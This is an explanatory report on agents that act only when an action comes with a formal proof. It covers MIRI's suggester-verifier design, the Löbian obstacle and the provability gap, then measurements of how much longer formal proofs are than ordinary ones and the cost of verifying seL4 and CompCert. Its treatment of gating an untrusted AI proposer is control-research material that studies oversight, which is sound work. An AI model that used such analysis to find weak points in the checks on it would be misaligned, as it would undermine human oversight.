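# Designing systems for formal proof: what proof costs, and what it leaves of performance

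## What does it mean to act only on proof, and which costs does that bring?

A formal proof is a mathematical argument broken into steps small and exact enough for a computer program to check. Engineers write formal proofs to show that software or a chip does what its designers intended, and mathematicians write them to make sure that a long argument has no gaps. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using them to control a powerful AI system that nobody fully trusts. The system would suggest actions, and a much simpler program would carry out only those that came with a formal proof that they are acceptable. Together, the two form a *proof-gated agent*. The agent relies on the proofs for its safety, but its usefulness depends on how many resources they take and how much performance it loses when it can't prove a good action acceptable with the resources available.

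The engineering side has existed for decades under the name of formal methods. Kumar and Fallenstein point out in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017) that these projects vary widely in what they prove, how closely their mathematical model matches the real machine, and how much effort they take. All three differences appear even with a one-line program.

### A proof about one small program

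Take a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

    larger(a, b) = if a ≤ b then b else a

Before anyone can prove that a program for finding the larger of two numbers, a and b, is correct, someone has to state exactly what it must do. That statement is the *specification*, and here it is easier to get wrong than the program. It should require the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them, which leaves only the right answer. A natural first attempt omits the last condition, so a function that returns |a| + |b| would also pass.

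The proof has two cases. If a ≤ b, the function returns b, which is at least a by assumption, trivially at least b, and equal to b. If a ≤ b is false, then b < a, because any two whole numbers can be ordered. The function then returns a, and all the clauses hold again.

To make this argument formal, an author would enter it in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean in which people write and check formal proofs. Most of the program helps the user by searching for steps, filling in routine ones and reporting what remains open. Nobody has to trust that part, because a small core, the *proof checker*, accepts or rejects the finished proof. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces this division to LCF, which Robin Milner described in 1972. In LCF and Isabelle, only the core can create an object of the type "theorem", so a faulty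 search routine may fail to find a proof but cannot get an invalid one accepted. Lean and Rocq record the whole proof as an object, which the core then checks. Either way, a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from, so a language model can propose the steps. In the loop that Stoskopf (2026) describes in *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, the proof assistant checks each step the model proposes and returns either the new state of the problem or an error.

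Once the checker accepts the proof, the function is correct for all of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, provided that the *trusted base* is also right. Tests would cover only the pairs that someone tried. The trusted base consists of the checker, the specification, and the models of the hardware and the environment.

In this example, the model of the hardware is the easiest part to get wrong. The whole numbers in the proof have no upper limit, while those in a processor often have 32 bits. If a programmer implements the test a ≤ b by computing a − b and checking the sign, then for a = 2,000,000,000 and b = −2,000,000,000 the difference is too big for 32 bits. It wraps around to a negative value, and the function wrongly returns b. With floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions, the proof fails at the step that assumes any two numbers compare one way or the other, because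 the format includes a special value, "not a number", for which every such comparison is false. The proof contains no mistake in either case, but it describes a different function from the one that runs. It also doesn't establish how long the function takes or whether returning the larger number was the right requirement.

Proofs also differ in how much they show. Proving all the clauses above establishes *functional correctness*, meaning that the program always behaves as its complete specification requires. A *safety property* is weaker and rules out only certain bad events, such as a crash. A function that always returns 0 never crashes, even if its specification requires a different result.

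### The suggester and the verifier

A precise version of the agent that acts only on proof comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Researchers there were worried about self-modification. An AI system that designs its own successor cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, because a successor it could fully predict would be no smarter than itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) therefore modelled agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, in a repeating pattern.

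The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues for starting from proof because people often use formal logic where they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and a machine considering a dangerous change to itself may need something similar. It also acknowledges that program verification might keep a "smart" military drone within its rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general who runs an entire war would be a different problem.

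Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, define the design, which they call the suggester-verifier architecture. The agent makes an observation o. A fallback policy supplies a default action for that observation, f(o). A second component, the suggester, is intelligent but not fully trusted, and tries to improve on the default. (The general word for such a component is *proposer*.) It returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof, in some theory T such as standard set theory, of the statement

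    EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

Here EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observation o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent checks the proof and takes action a if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default action. Kumar and Fallenstein write this procedure in three lines of pseudocode.

The agent either takes the default action or takes one that T proves is at least as good. Anyone who believes the theorems of T must therefore believe that the agent does at least as well as the default, whatever the suggester proposes. The default can be as modest as doing nothing, which, as Fallenstein and Soares remark, is at least unlikely to destroy the world. Any further benefit has to come from the suggester, and the verifier does not check how large it is.

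The agent never has to compute EU for a particular action. It only holds a definition of the function, which contains essentially its whole model of the environment. The trusted base is therefore enormous, even if the verifier is small. If EU misdescribes the world, much as unlimited whole numbers misdescribed the 32-bit processor, valid proofs can permit harmful actions.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, give the more everyday example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but must accept updates to itself. The system could require each update to come with a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and check separately that the update leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. The designers would then have to establish, once, that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true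 conclusions.

In Amin's recent version of the pattern, the proposer can be a language model. The demonstration uses an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose own rules can be changed. The gate accepted a change that lets a number act as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, because a proof in Lean showed that the change adds behaviour without altering existing behaviour. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numeric result, because no such proof exists for it.

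A harder problem arises when an agent considers a successor that has its own gate, with the same verifier and the same theory T. The successor will depart from its fallback only on the basis of what T proves. To conclude that the successor will act well, the agent has to prove, inside T, that whatever T proves is true. Applied to the false statement 0 = 1, this principle amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe copy of itself. This is called the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

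Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes things worse, because an agent whose task is to press a button at some point can then reason at every moment that a later version will press it, and so never press it. Giving each successor a weaker theory than its parent's is safer, but an agent that starts seven levels above the weakest theory can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in a construction that allows unlimited rewrites, provided the claims concern what happens within a finite time.

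They did not expect real agents to act on proof alone. They call it "not a realistic assumption" that an agent reasons about its environment through formal logic, but defend the model on the narrower ground that logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, is a natural one for reasoning about the source code of a future version. MIRI's *New report* (2015), on their follow-up paper *Vingean Reflection*, also calls it unlikely that real-world agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and treats proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The later *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility and need not prove that their actions meet a criterion.

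### The provability gap

A gate that accepts only proved actions will turn away some good ones. The *provability gap* is the value lost because the best action lacks an affordable proof and the agent takes a provable one instead. In the notation above, let P be the set of actions for which the suggester can find a valid proof within its time and computing budget, with the default included. If the suggester offers the best action in P, then

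    gap = (highest EU of any action) − (highest EU of any action in P)

Suppose the fallback is worth 0.50, the best available action 0.90, and the best action with a feasible proof 0.65. Acting only on proof then loses 0.25. The loss could not have exceeded 0.40, the difference between the best action and the fallback, so a good fallback limits the damage. If the fallback is to do nothing, the loss can be as large as everything the agent could have contributed.

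The best action is by definition at least as good as the default, so the statement that the suggester has to prove is always true of it. The gap therefore comes entirely from true statements without a usable proof, not from the gate stopping bad proposals. Some of these statements have no proof in the theory T, and the Löbian obstacle is the standard example. Others have a proof that would take too long to find, and more computing power or better search can help only with these.

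In an online exchange, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant granted that an agent acting only on proof would forgo some changes that are safe but not provably safe, and did not find this restriction severe. The reply did not dispute that, but said that MIRI's work started from this very strategy and that the objection to it was the Löbian obstacle. The restriction may still be mild in one domain and crippling in another, and we can't determine which by logic alone.

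### Two costs and two strategies

Proof costs labour, and it can also cost performance. The small function from before shows how they trade against each other. On processors where a conditional jump is slow, programmers have sometimes avoided the "if" with a trick on the bits of the two numbers:

    larger(a, b) = a xor ((a xor b) and −(a < b))

The comparison a < b counts as 1 or 0. When it is 1, its negative is a row of ones in binary, so the "and" leaves a xor b unchanged and the expression equals b. When it is 0, the part after the first a is 0, so the expression equals a. The trick works, but proving it requires facts about how processors represent negative numbers and what "xor" does to each bit, while the proof of the plain version needed two short cases.

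Someone who wants a verified function can keep the trick and do the extra proving. This strategy of proving a finished object keeps the speed but takes more labour. They can instead write the plain version because it is easy to prove. This is *design for verifiability*, which means choosing a system's structure, before or while building it, so that its correctness is easier to prove. It saves labour but may lose speed. It may also lose none, because a modern compiler often turns the plain "if" into code without a jump. The compiler is then part of the trusted base.

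A proof-gated agent has to find a proof before it acts, and its builders also have to prove the gate correct. Kumar and Fallenstein tried to do the latter for an agent in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can inspect, build and reprogram one another. They had a partial proof by 2017, and estimated the work of implementing a self-improving agent there at 4 person-years (years of full-time work by one person), on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. This was more than they had anticipated. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) had already reported difficulties in the implementation that were not obvious from the theory.

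After that, the suggester has to produce a new proof for each departure from the default. In Botworld, each of these proofs has to include an internal copy of the world, a definition of the agent's utility and the machinery for reasoning about successors, and the time the existing software needed grew faster than the number of definitions. Here too, the suggester can search either for a proof of the best plan or for a plan that is easy to prove. The second strategy takes less work but widens the provability gap.

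These are estimates and experiences from a toy world. Measurements have to come from finished work of other kinds, chiefly verified software and formalized mathematics. Mathematics shows the labour alone, because a theorem has no running speed to lose, and the same argument often exists in both ordinary prose and formal text, so the two can be compared. Verified software shows both the labour and any loss of performance. The teams behind the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert recorded their effort, and both programs can be timed against unverified competitors. Software is also close to the case Fallenstein and Soares thought best suited to proof, claims about source code.

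Both bodies of evidence are biased, however. People chose these kernels, compilers and theorems partly because a proof looked feasible, but an agent can't choose its situations as freely. They could also say what they wanted to prove, whereas in 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein considered proofs about AI systems premature because the specifications were still unclear.

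## How much longer is a formal proof than an ordinary mathematical one?

Mathematicians leave out steps they expect the reader to fill in. A formal proof is nearly always longer than an ordinary one because a proof checker accepts no gaps, and the search routines around it can fill only small ones. N. G. de Bruijn, who created Automath, one of the earliest systems for checking proofs by computer, called the ratio of the two lengths the *loss factor*. Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* quotes his estimate of "something like 10 or 20" for very careful ordinary mathematics. De Bruijn added that the factor is constant and "does not increase if we go further in the book".

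For anyone planning a large proof, it matters more that the factor is constant than how large it is. With a constant factor, the last chapter of a book takes about as much work per page to formalize as the first. If the factor rose from chapter to chapter, long arguments would soon become infeasible to formalize.

There is a good reason to expect that it could rise, because later chapters rest on earlier ones. What prevents this is the habit of proving a fact once, giving it a name, and citing the name afterwards. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives a rule for when this saves space. If the proof of a fact has size p and later steps use the fact u times, naming it pays when

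    (u − 1) · p > u + 1

The left side is the total size of the copies avoided, and the right side is the length added by the name and its citations. Naming a proof of size 50 that later steps use ten times removes 450 units of length and adds 11. The savings multiply when named facts use other named facts. If every fact in a chain uses the previous one twice, the written-out text doubles at each link, and after 300 links it is about 2^300 times as long. Some proofs in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, have this structure and would be 2^300 to 2^450 times longer if written out in full.

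### Measuring the factor

Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist in Nijmegen, replaced de Bruijn's guess with measurements. The *de Bruijn factor* of a formalization is its size divided by the size of the informal text it translates. The informal text is stored as TeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians write in. The factor exists only for translations, because a proof composed directly in a proof assistant has no informal text to compare it with.

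File size alone is a poor measure of a proof's length. The TeX command for "if and only if" takes 15 characters, while a proof assistant may use only three (<=>), and indenting with spaces instead of tabs makes a file bigger without adding any content. Wiedijk therefore computes both an *apparent* factor, which compares the files as they are, and an *intrinsic* factor, which compares them after the compression program gzip has removed most of the repetition.

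His first case is Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a short book that builds up arithmetic as far as the complex numbers. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated it into Automath in the 1970s.

| | Landau's text | Automath text | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 189K | 736K | 3.9 (apparent) |
| Compressed | 42K | 155K | 3.7 (intrinsic) |

One fragment shows where the extra text comes from. Landau says that 1 belongs to a certain set M by Theorem 24. He adds that not every number does, since for each y, y + 1 > y and so y + 1 is not in M. The Automath version takes eight named steps, one of which only turns "y + 1 is greater than y" into "y + 1 is not less than or equal to y".

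Even in de Bruijn's own system, the measured factor was well below his 10 or 20. But Landau's book is a favourable case, because it was meant to leave almost nothing out. Wiedijk's other two examples use Mizar, a system with a language closer to ordinary mathematics. For a section of a computer science paper on finite topology, the intrinsic factor was 3.1, hardly better than Automath's. The paper was looser than Landau's book, and at one point has only the remark that some facts "are easily derived", so Mizar's greater power went into filling gaps. For four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices, the intrinsic factor was 4.1 and the apparent one 6.7. The two differ here, although Wiedijk says they are generally about the same, so a factor reported without mention of compression could be off by more than half.

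### Why "about four" is partly a choice

Wiedijk later collected ten measurements of nine texts on a web page, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, which he last changed in 2012. Six of the measurements lie between 3.1 and 4.1. A one-page proof about orderings measured 1.3 in one system and 1.1 in another. The lowest and highest differ by a factor of twenty, from 0.44 for a page of number theory, less than half the length of the original, to 8.8 for a page of topological analysis.

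He attributes the cluster around four to people's tendency to pick texts whose difficulty suits their system. If he is right, the figure partly reflects which texts people choose. A text that would come out at 30 never reaches the list, because nobody chooses it or because somebody starts it and gives up.

Later measurements fit this reading. In *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle*, Paulson (2025) translated a 2023 result on Ramsey numbers, chosen as a hard test for Isabelle. A Ramsey number is the smallest size at which a network must contain k points joined in a single colour, however its links are coloured red and blue. The factor was 5.6, which Paulson calls relatively high; he calls four common. One lemma, whose original proof takes less than a page, needed some 350 lines. Within it, two inequalities that the original paper writes in one formula took more than 70 lines. The resulting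 bound was slightly weaker than the original but still enough for the rest of the argument.

At the other end is a one-page proof of a special case of the union-closed conjecture, which concerns families of sets. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, report a factor below 1, although 53 of their 240 lines prove things that the original paper skips. They credit their earlier formalization of the necessary theory of sums of sets and Isabelle's automatic search, Sledgehammer, which proved many steps in one line each. They also warn that the original paper's file includes a literature review and a bibliography, which don't need to be formalized. They compared the formal text with plain text extracted from the paper, not with its TeX source, so their figure isn't quite comparable with Wiedijk's either. In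 their experience, a factor of four is more typical and ten is not unusual, while *Thinking Machines* (2025) cites estimates of 5 to 10 for modern systems.

### Expansion within a single project

Some parts of a text expand much more than others when formalized, which an average over the whole text doesn't show. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, had AI agents formalize the main theorem about matrix-product states, a standard way to describe quantum systems arranged in a chain. They found that algebraic arguments usually grew by a small factor, while arguments about the spectrum of an operator grew about tenfold. In one comparison, roughly 240 lines of ordinary mathematics became 650 lines of Lean. A single appeal to the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which a physicist would cite in half a sentence, became more than 150 lines, and a step that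 separates the blocks of a matrix took more than 800. However, one four-line algebraic proof also grew tenfold.

The expansion happened mostly because Mathlib had no Perron–Frobenius theorem in the form the agents needed, so they had to prove its consequences themselves. How much a line expands therefore depends less on its difficulty than on whether somebody has already formalized the results it cites.

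Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed data in *FORMATHEORIA*. They used AI agents to translate part of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, and they list the source pages and lines of Lean for 46 sections of two books. Two one-page sections differ more than twentyfold in total lines (5,034 and 103,572) but only about twofold in newly written lines, because the totals include the parts of Mathlib that each section draws on. Longer sections vary far more in new lines. Three eight-page sections took 174, 4,009 and 73,314. Across all 46 sections, the correlation between pages and new lines is 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Within each book it is 0.70 or a little higher, so page counts predict formal length tolerably well for one author's style but poorly across authors.

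The same tables permit a rough test of de Bruijn's constancy. The two books, one by Bender and Glauberman and the other by Peterfalvi, contain the proof of the odd order theorem, which Georges Gonthier and collaborators had already formalized by hand in Rocq by 2012. Dividing lines by pages for the earlier and later half of each book's main sections gives:

| Sections | Rocq, lines per page | Lean, lines per page |
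|---|---|---|
| Bender–Glauberman 1–8 | 126 | 1,096 |
| Bender–Glauberman 9–16 | 163 | 1,777 |
| Peterfalvi, Part I, 1–7 | 223 | 2,766 |
| Peterfalvi, Part I, 8–14 | 216 | 5,457 |

In the Rocq version, the expansion rises by about 30% through the first book and stays flat through the second, which is close to what de Bruijn claimed. In the Lean version, it rises by about 60% and then doubles. Pages are a cruder measure than compressed files, and the later sections may be denser. But both versions start from the same pages, so the text alone can't explain the difference between them.

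A more likely explanation is how the authors organized the formal text. Nie and colleagues describe long stretches in Peterfalvi's later sections that only repackage assumptions and transfer results from one representation to another. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) found that the median proof is 22 to 49 tokens long in AI-generated Lean libraries and 10 to 17 in human-written ones. It also found that the AI-generated libraries keep more intermediate facts inside a proof, where no other proof can cite them. If so, the constant ratio that de Bruijn observed depends on authors abbreviating well.

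Formal proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in length. For the whole odd order theorem, the Lean text has 626,021 lines and the Rocq text 40,549, a ratio of about fifteen to one. Nie and colleagues caution that the Rocq team could build on a library containing much of the group theory, which the team had developed largely for this proof. Differences between the languages may also contribute to the gap.

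### What the factor leaves out

The first omission is the library. The union-closed proof is short because earlier work had paid for its foundations, and the factor counts that work as free. Wiedijk tried to price it in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*. He took as his target the mathematics that every working mathematician knows, which he equated with the undergraduate curriculum. The six Dutch universities that taught the subject agreed on almost exactly the same twelve courses. He then multiplied:

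    12 subjects × 400 pages × 3 kilobytes per page × 4 × 2.5/1024 person-years per kilobyte ≈ 140 person-years

The factor of 4 is the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary proof. The labour rate lies between the roughly 3 person-years per megabyte of formal text that a Nijmegen project spent on the fundamental theorem of algebra and the roughly 2 spent on the Mizar library.

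His formula implies a library of some 56 megabytes. Mathlib has probably passed that. *2 million* (van Doorn, 2025) announced that it had reached two million lines on 28 October 2025, after roughly eight years, and Asher and Pellegrino counted 2,358,000 a year later. At an assumed 40 characters a line, the later count comes to more than 90 megabytes. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* credits 588 contributors. The line counts need some care, however. In the discussion under van Doorn's announcement, another user ran a line counter over the main folders and found only about 1.25 million lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments.

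Mathlib is also incomplete, despite its size. Lu and colleagues reported in 2026 that it lacked Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and the Jordan normal form, a standard topic in undergraduate linear algebra. Contributors have gone far beyond Wiedijk's curriculum in some areas and left gaps in others. Wiedijk had already observed a similar pattern in the Mizar library, which had 700 articles and had taken about 90 person-years of work.

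The factor also leaves out human time. A formal proof four times as long as the original can take much more than four times the work, because typing is a small part of it. Wiedijk's estimate of 140 person-years for 4,800 pages comes to about a week and a half per page. In *Formal verification*, a 2014 exchange on a foundations of mathematics mailing list, one participant estimated that a page took about 1 hour to typeset and 40 hours to formalize, and another estimated a week to formalize it. On those figures, the ratio in time was about ten times the ratio in length. In Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that formalizing a proof took ten times as long as writing it the conventional way, and hoped that AI would bring this ratio below one. Paulson's Ramsey proof took 251 days, even though he could consult an existing Lean proof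 of the same theorem whenever he got stuck.

Much of that time goes into gaps in the informal text. Paulson found that the paper's first lemma holds only for sufficiently large numbers, a condition the paper doesn't mention there and whose exact form becomes clear only 19 pages later. He couldn't work out a passing reference to a "simple (and standard) 1st moment argument" until he checked how it had been interpreted in the Lean proof. One proof contained a real error, which he repaired with help from one of the mathematicians who wrote the paper. This work affects the ratio only by adding some lines to the formal proof. Wiedijk's most extreme example is the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop in the plane separates an inside from an outside. A textbook gives it only a few lines. When he wrote his estimate, the Mizar project had been formalizing it since 1992, had spent about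 4 person-years on it, and hadn't finished.

Finally, using the factor means treating the formal proof as a translation of the informal one, but large projects often depart from their source. Nie and colleagues' agents replaced one theorem in Bender and Glauberman's book with a related one from elsewhere. DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that it is not obvious what it means for a formal proof to correspond to a particular human argument, rather than merely having the same conclusion. They compare a paper on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which has 17 labelled statements in about 13,000 words, with its Lean version, which has at least 910 declarations. The Lean version has about nine times as many declarations as the paper has statements, even when all the paper's numbered formulae and prose definitions are counted as statements.

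People have to read only the statements, not the proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that ten AI-written proofs published by OpenAI contained 20.6 megabytes of proof and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements were still harder to judge than their length suggests, because the reader also had to compare 218 specially defined terms with their usual meanings.

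### What a constant factor would show

Formalization projects are now large enough that if the ratio of formal to ordinary proof length grew with size, the growth should be visible. Nie and colleagues collected the figures for the three older projects below.

| Formal proof | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem (Rocq) | about 40,000, or 150,000 with libraries | 6 years |
| Kepler conjecture on sphere packing (HOL Light and Isabelle) | about 500,000 | 11 years, about 20 person-years |
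| Liquid Tensor Experiment (Lean) | about 90,000 | about 18 months |
| Diagonal Ramsey numbers (Isabelle) | about 12,500 | 251 days |
| Parts of the classification of finite simple groups (Lean, AI-written) | more than 994,000 | about 7 months |

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote 126,367 lines in 110 days to formalize a result in quantum complexity theory. AI agents have also produced libraries larger than Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino put one of these, Tau Ceti, at 6.5 million lines, and the AI-maintained archive that *Lean Pool* (2026) describes has 3.2 million. Asher and Pellegrino left the 2026 proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the full classification out of their comparison because proofs that big would take too many resources to build and analyse.

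If the factor is roughly constant, the formal text grows in proportion to the ordinary proof, so a 500-page proof should need about ten times as much formal text as a 50-page proof in the same field. The Rocq figures support this for careful human authors, and it has held well enough for large projects to finish very long proofs.

But the factor only compares one proof with another. It doesn't measure how long a proof a given claim needs, which determines how much work a proof-gated agent has to do. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but its ordinary proof runs to hundreds of pages, before any formalization. In software, where the claim is a specification, proofs can grow roughly with the square of the specification's size, even if the ratio of formal to informal proof length stays constant.

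Every measured factor also starts from an argument that somebody had already found. The agent's suggester usually has to find the argument as well as formalize it, and the ratios leave out the resources used in failed searches. If an action depends on the equivalent of the Jordan curve theorem, a few lines of ordinary reasoning may rely on foundations that would take years to formalize, and the agent will take its default action instead.

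## What did proof add to the cost of seL4 and CompCert?

A program can work without a proof, so the effort of proving it can be compared with the effort of writing it. A team at the Australian research organisation NICTA proved the kernel seL4 correct, and a team led by Xavier Leroy at the French institute INRIA wrote the compiler CompCert and proved it correct.

People quote the effort on seL4 as 11, 20 or 25 person-years, and its cost as $127 to $700 per line of code. Most of these figures are right; they differ because they count different work.

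### What the two theorems cover

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can damage everything else on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel kept as small as possible. seL4 is a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a proof in Isabelle of the kernel's functional correctness.

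It is a *refinement proof*, which means that it shows a concrete program to do only what a more abstract description allows. The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification (A) states what each request to the kernel does. The executable specification (E) adds the data structures and algorithms, and comes from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The C code (C) is what runs. The team proved

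    E refines A,   C refines E,   and therefore   C refines A

For each step they defined a relation R between the states of the two systems. They then showed that if R holds between a concrete state s and an abstract state σ, and the concrete system can move from s to s′, then the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. If the two systems start in related states, the abstract system can therefore match any sequence of moves the concrete system makes. This means the C code can never do anything the abstract specification rules out.

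The theorem holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are malicious. It implies that the kernel never crashes, loops forever or follows an invalid pointer. But in 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache management were correct, and they left the code that starts the kernel out of the proof. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports in *Proof Statistics* that the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The proof also can't show that the specification describes what users want, although the specification is a third as long as the C code and simpler to reason about.

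A compiler translates the programs that people write into instructions for a processor. The theorem about CompCert, as stated by Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, applies to every source program S, compiled program P and behaviour B:

    if Compile(S) = OK(P), and S has behaviour B, and B is not a failure,
    then P has behaviour B

A behaviour is the program's input and output and whether it ever stops. Failures are errors such as reading past the end of an array. The compiler may also reject a program, and Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. Similarly, a proof-gated agent would keep its guarantee if it always took the default action.

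CompCert's users still have to trust the formal definitions of C and of the assembly language, the unproved parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the proved code into a working program, and Coq (now Rocq).

### Where the effort on seL4 went

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the fullest account.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
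|---|---|
| Designing and coding the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| The two formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that E refines A | 8 |
| Proof that C refines E | 3 |
| Proof of an optimised path for messages between programs | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |
| A more abstract model of access rights, with its proof | 2 |

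These entries add up to about 31 person-years. The correctness proof, with its tools and specifications, took 20.5 of them, more than nine times the work of designing and coding the kernel. The larger entries are rough estimates, but for the security proofs, the optimised path and the model of access rights, the team counted each contributor's hours week by week.

About 80% of the work on the proof that E refines A, or more than 6 person-years, went into *invariants*, which are statements about the system's state that every operation must preserve. The team proved more than 150, including one that every link in a certain list points to an object of the right kind. Invariants take a lot of work to prove because someone has to check every operation in the kernel, including, in this example, those that don't use the list but might still damage it.

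Later proofs took less effort where they could build on this work. Integrity, which roughly means that a program can change only what it has authority to change, took 7.4 person-months. The team proved it for the short abstract specification, and the refinement proof showed that it also held for the C code. They estimate that proving it directly for the C code would have taken ten times as long. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, because refinement doesn't preserve it automatically. The abstract specification left some choices open, and a kernel can leak a secret through how it makes them. The team spent 18.5 of those person-months removing the open choices and repairing the existing proofs.

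The proof about the machine code, which relies partly on automatic solvers, removed the need to assume that the compiler is correct. The verification still assumes that the assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware are correct.

### Why the published figures disagree

The figure of 11 person-years covers only the two refinement proofs. Adding the tools and specifications gives 20.5, which people usually round to 20, and adding the kernel itself gives 22.7. Sources differ on what the figure of 25 covers. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* uses it for the verification effort, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, and assigns about 12 of those person-years to the kernel proof. Trustworthy Systems gives the same total but includes the kernel's design and coding.

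Published figures for the size of the proof also differ in what they count. Klein and colleagues counted 110,000 lines for the proof that E refines A and 55,000 for the proof that C refines E, or 165,000 in total. Their figure of 200,000 also includes the proof framework, libraries and machine-generated proofs. Gernot Heiser, a co-author of both seL4 papers, complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that others keep quoting the 200,000 lines and 20 person-years as the cost of the kernel proof. He gives 165,000 as the number of lines written by hand, which may be slightly low because people presumably wrote some of the framework and libraries by hand too. The group's own statistics page, however, describes all 200,000 lines as manually written. By 2014 the proofs and specifications together had grown to 480,000 lines.

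The costs per line are harder to compare because they assume different prices for a person-year. The price each one assumes is the cost per line times 8,700 lines, divided by the person-years of effort it covers.

| Cost per line | Work covered | Implied price of a person-year |
|---|---|---|
| $700 (Klein) | 25 person-years, the whole project | about $244,000 |
| just under $350 (Klein) | 12 person-years, the kernel proof | about $254,000 |
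| $362 (2014 paper) | 22.7 person-years, kernel, proof and tools | about $139,000 |
| $127 (2014 paper) | 8 person-years, estimate for a similar new kernel | about $138,000 |

The $350 and $362 figures are similar but measure different things. The $362 covers almost twice as much work, priced at little more than half the rate. The mismatch has caused at least one error. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser cites the 2014 paper for a cost of less than $400 per line without the one-off spending on tools, but the paper's $362 includes that spending. Without the 9 person-years for tools, the cost falls to about $218 per line.

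The 2009 paper also overstates the cost of high-level security certification, which makes proof look far too cheap by comparison. It gives the cost as $10,000 per line, or $87 million for a program of seL4's size. Klein and colleagues later corrected this "embarrassing typo" to $1,000 per line.

### How many times more than what?

Any single multiplier for the effort of proof depends on what work is counted and what it is compared with. The table below uses three totals for seL4: all work up to 2009, the same work without the reusable tools, and the team's estimate for doing it again on a new kernel.

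| Compared with | Its cost | All work (22.7 person-years) | Without tools (13.7) | Estimated repeat (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quickly written kernel | about 1 person-year | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| seL4's own design and code | 2.2 person-years | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A standard estimate from code size | 4 person-years | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| The Pistachio kernel | 6 person-years | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| High-level security certification | $1,000 per line | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

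A 2012 article claimed that a verified system costs 25 times as much as one with no verification, testing or quality assurance. That figure probably comes from the top row. Toby (2015), a member of the seL4 team, wrote on its mailing list that he suspected it came from the 25 person-years. He recalled an estimate of about one person-year for a kernel like MINIX, a small operating system, and thought it meaningless to compare verified software with "rubbish".

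Comparing the effort of the proof with the effort of writing seL4's own code has the same flaw, because it ignores the time needed to find the code's defects by other means. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof about it began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes, and some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The 2.2 person-years therefore produced a kernel that still had at least 144 defects.

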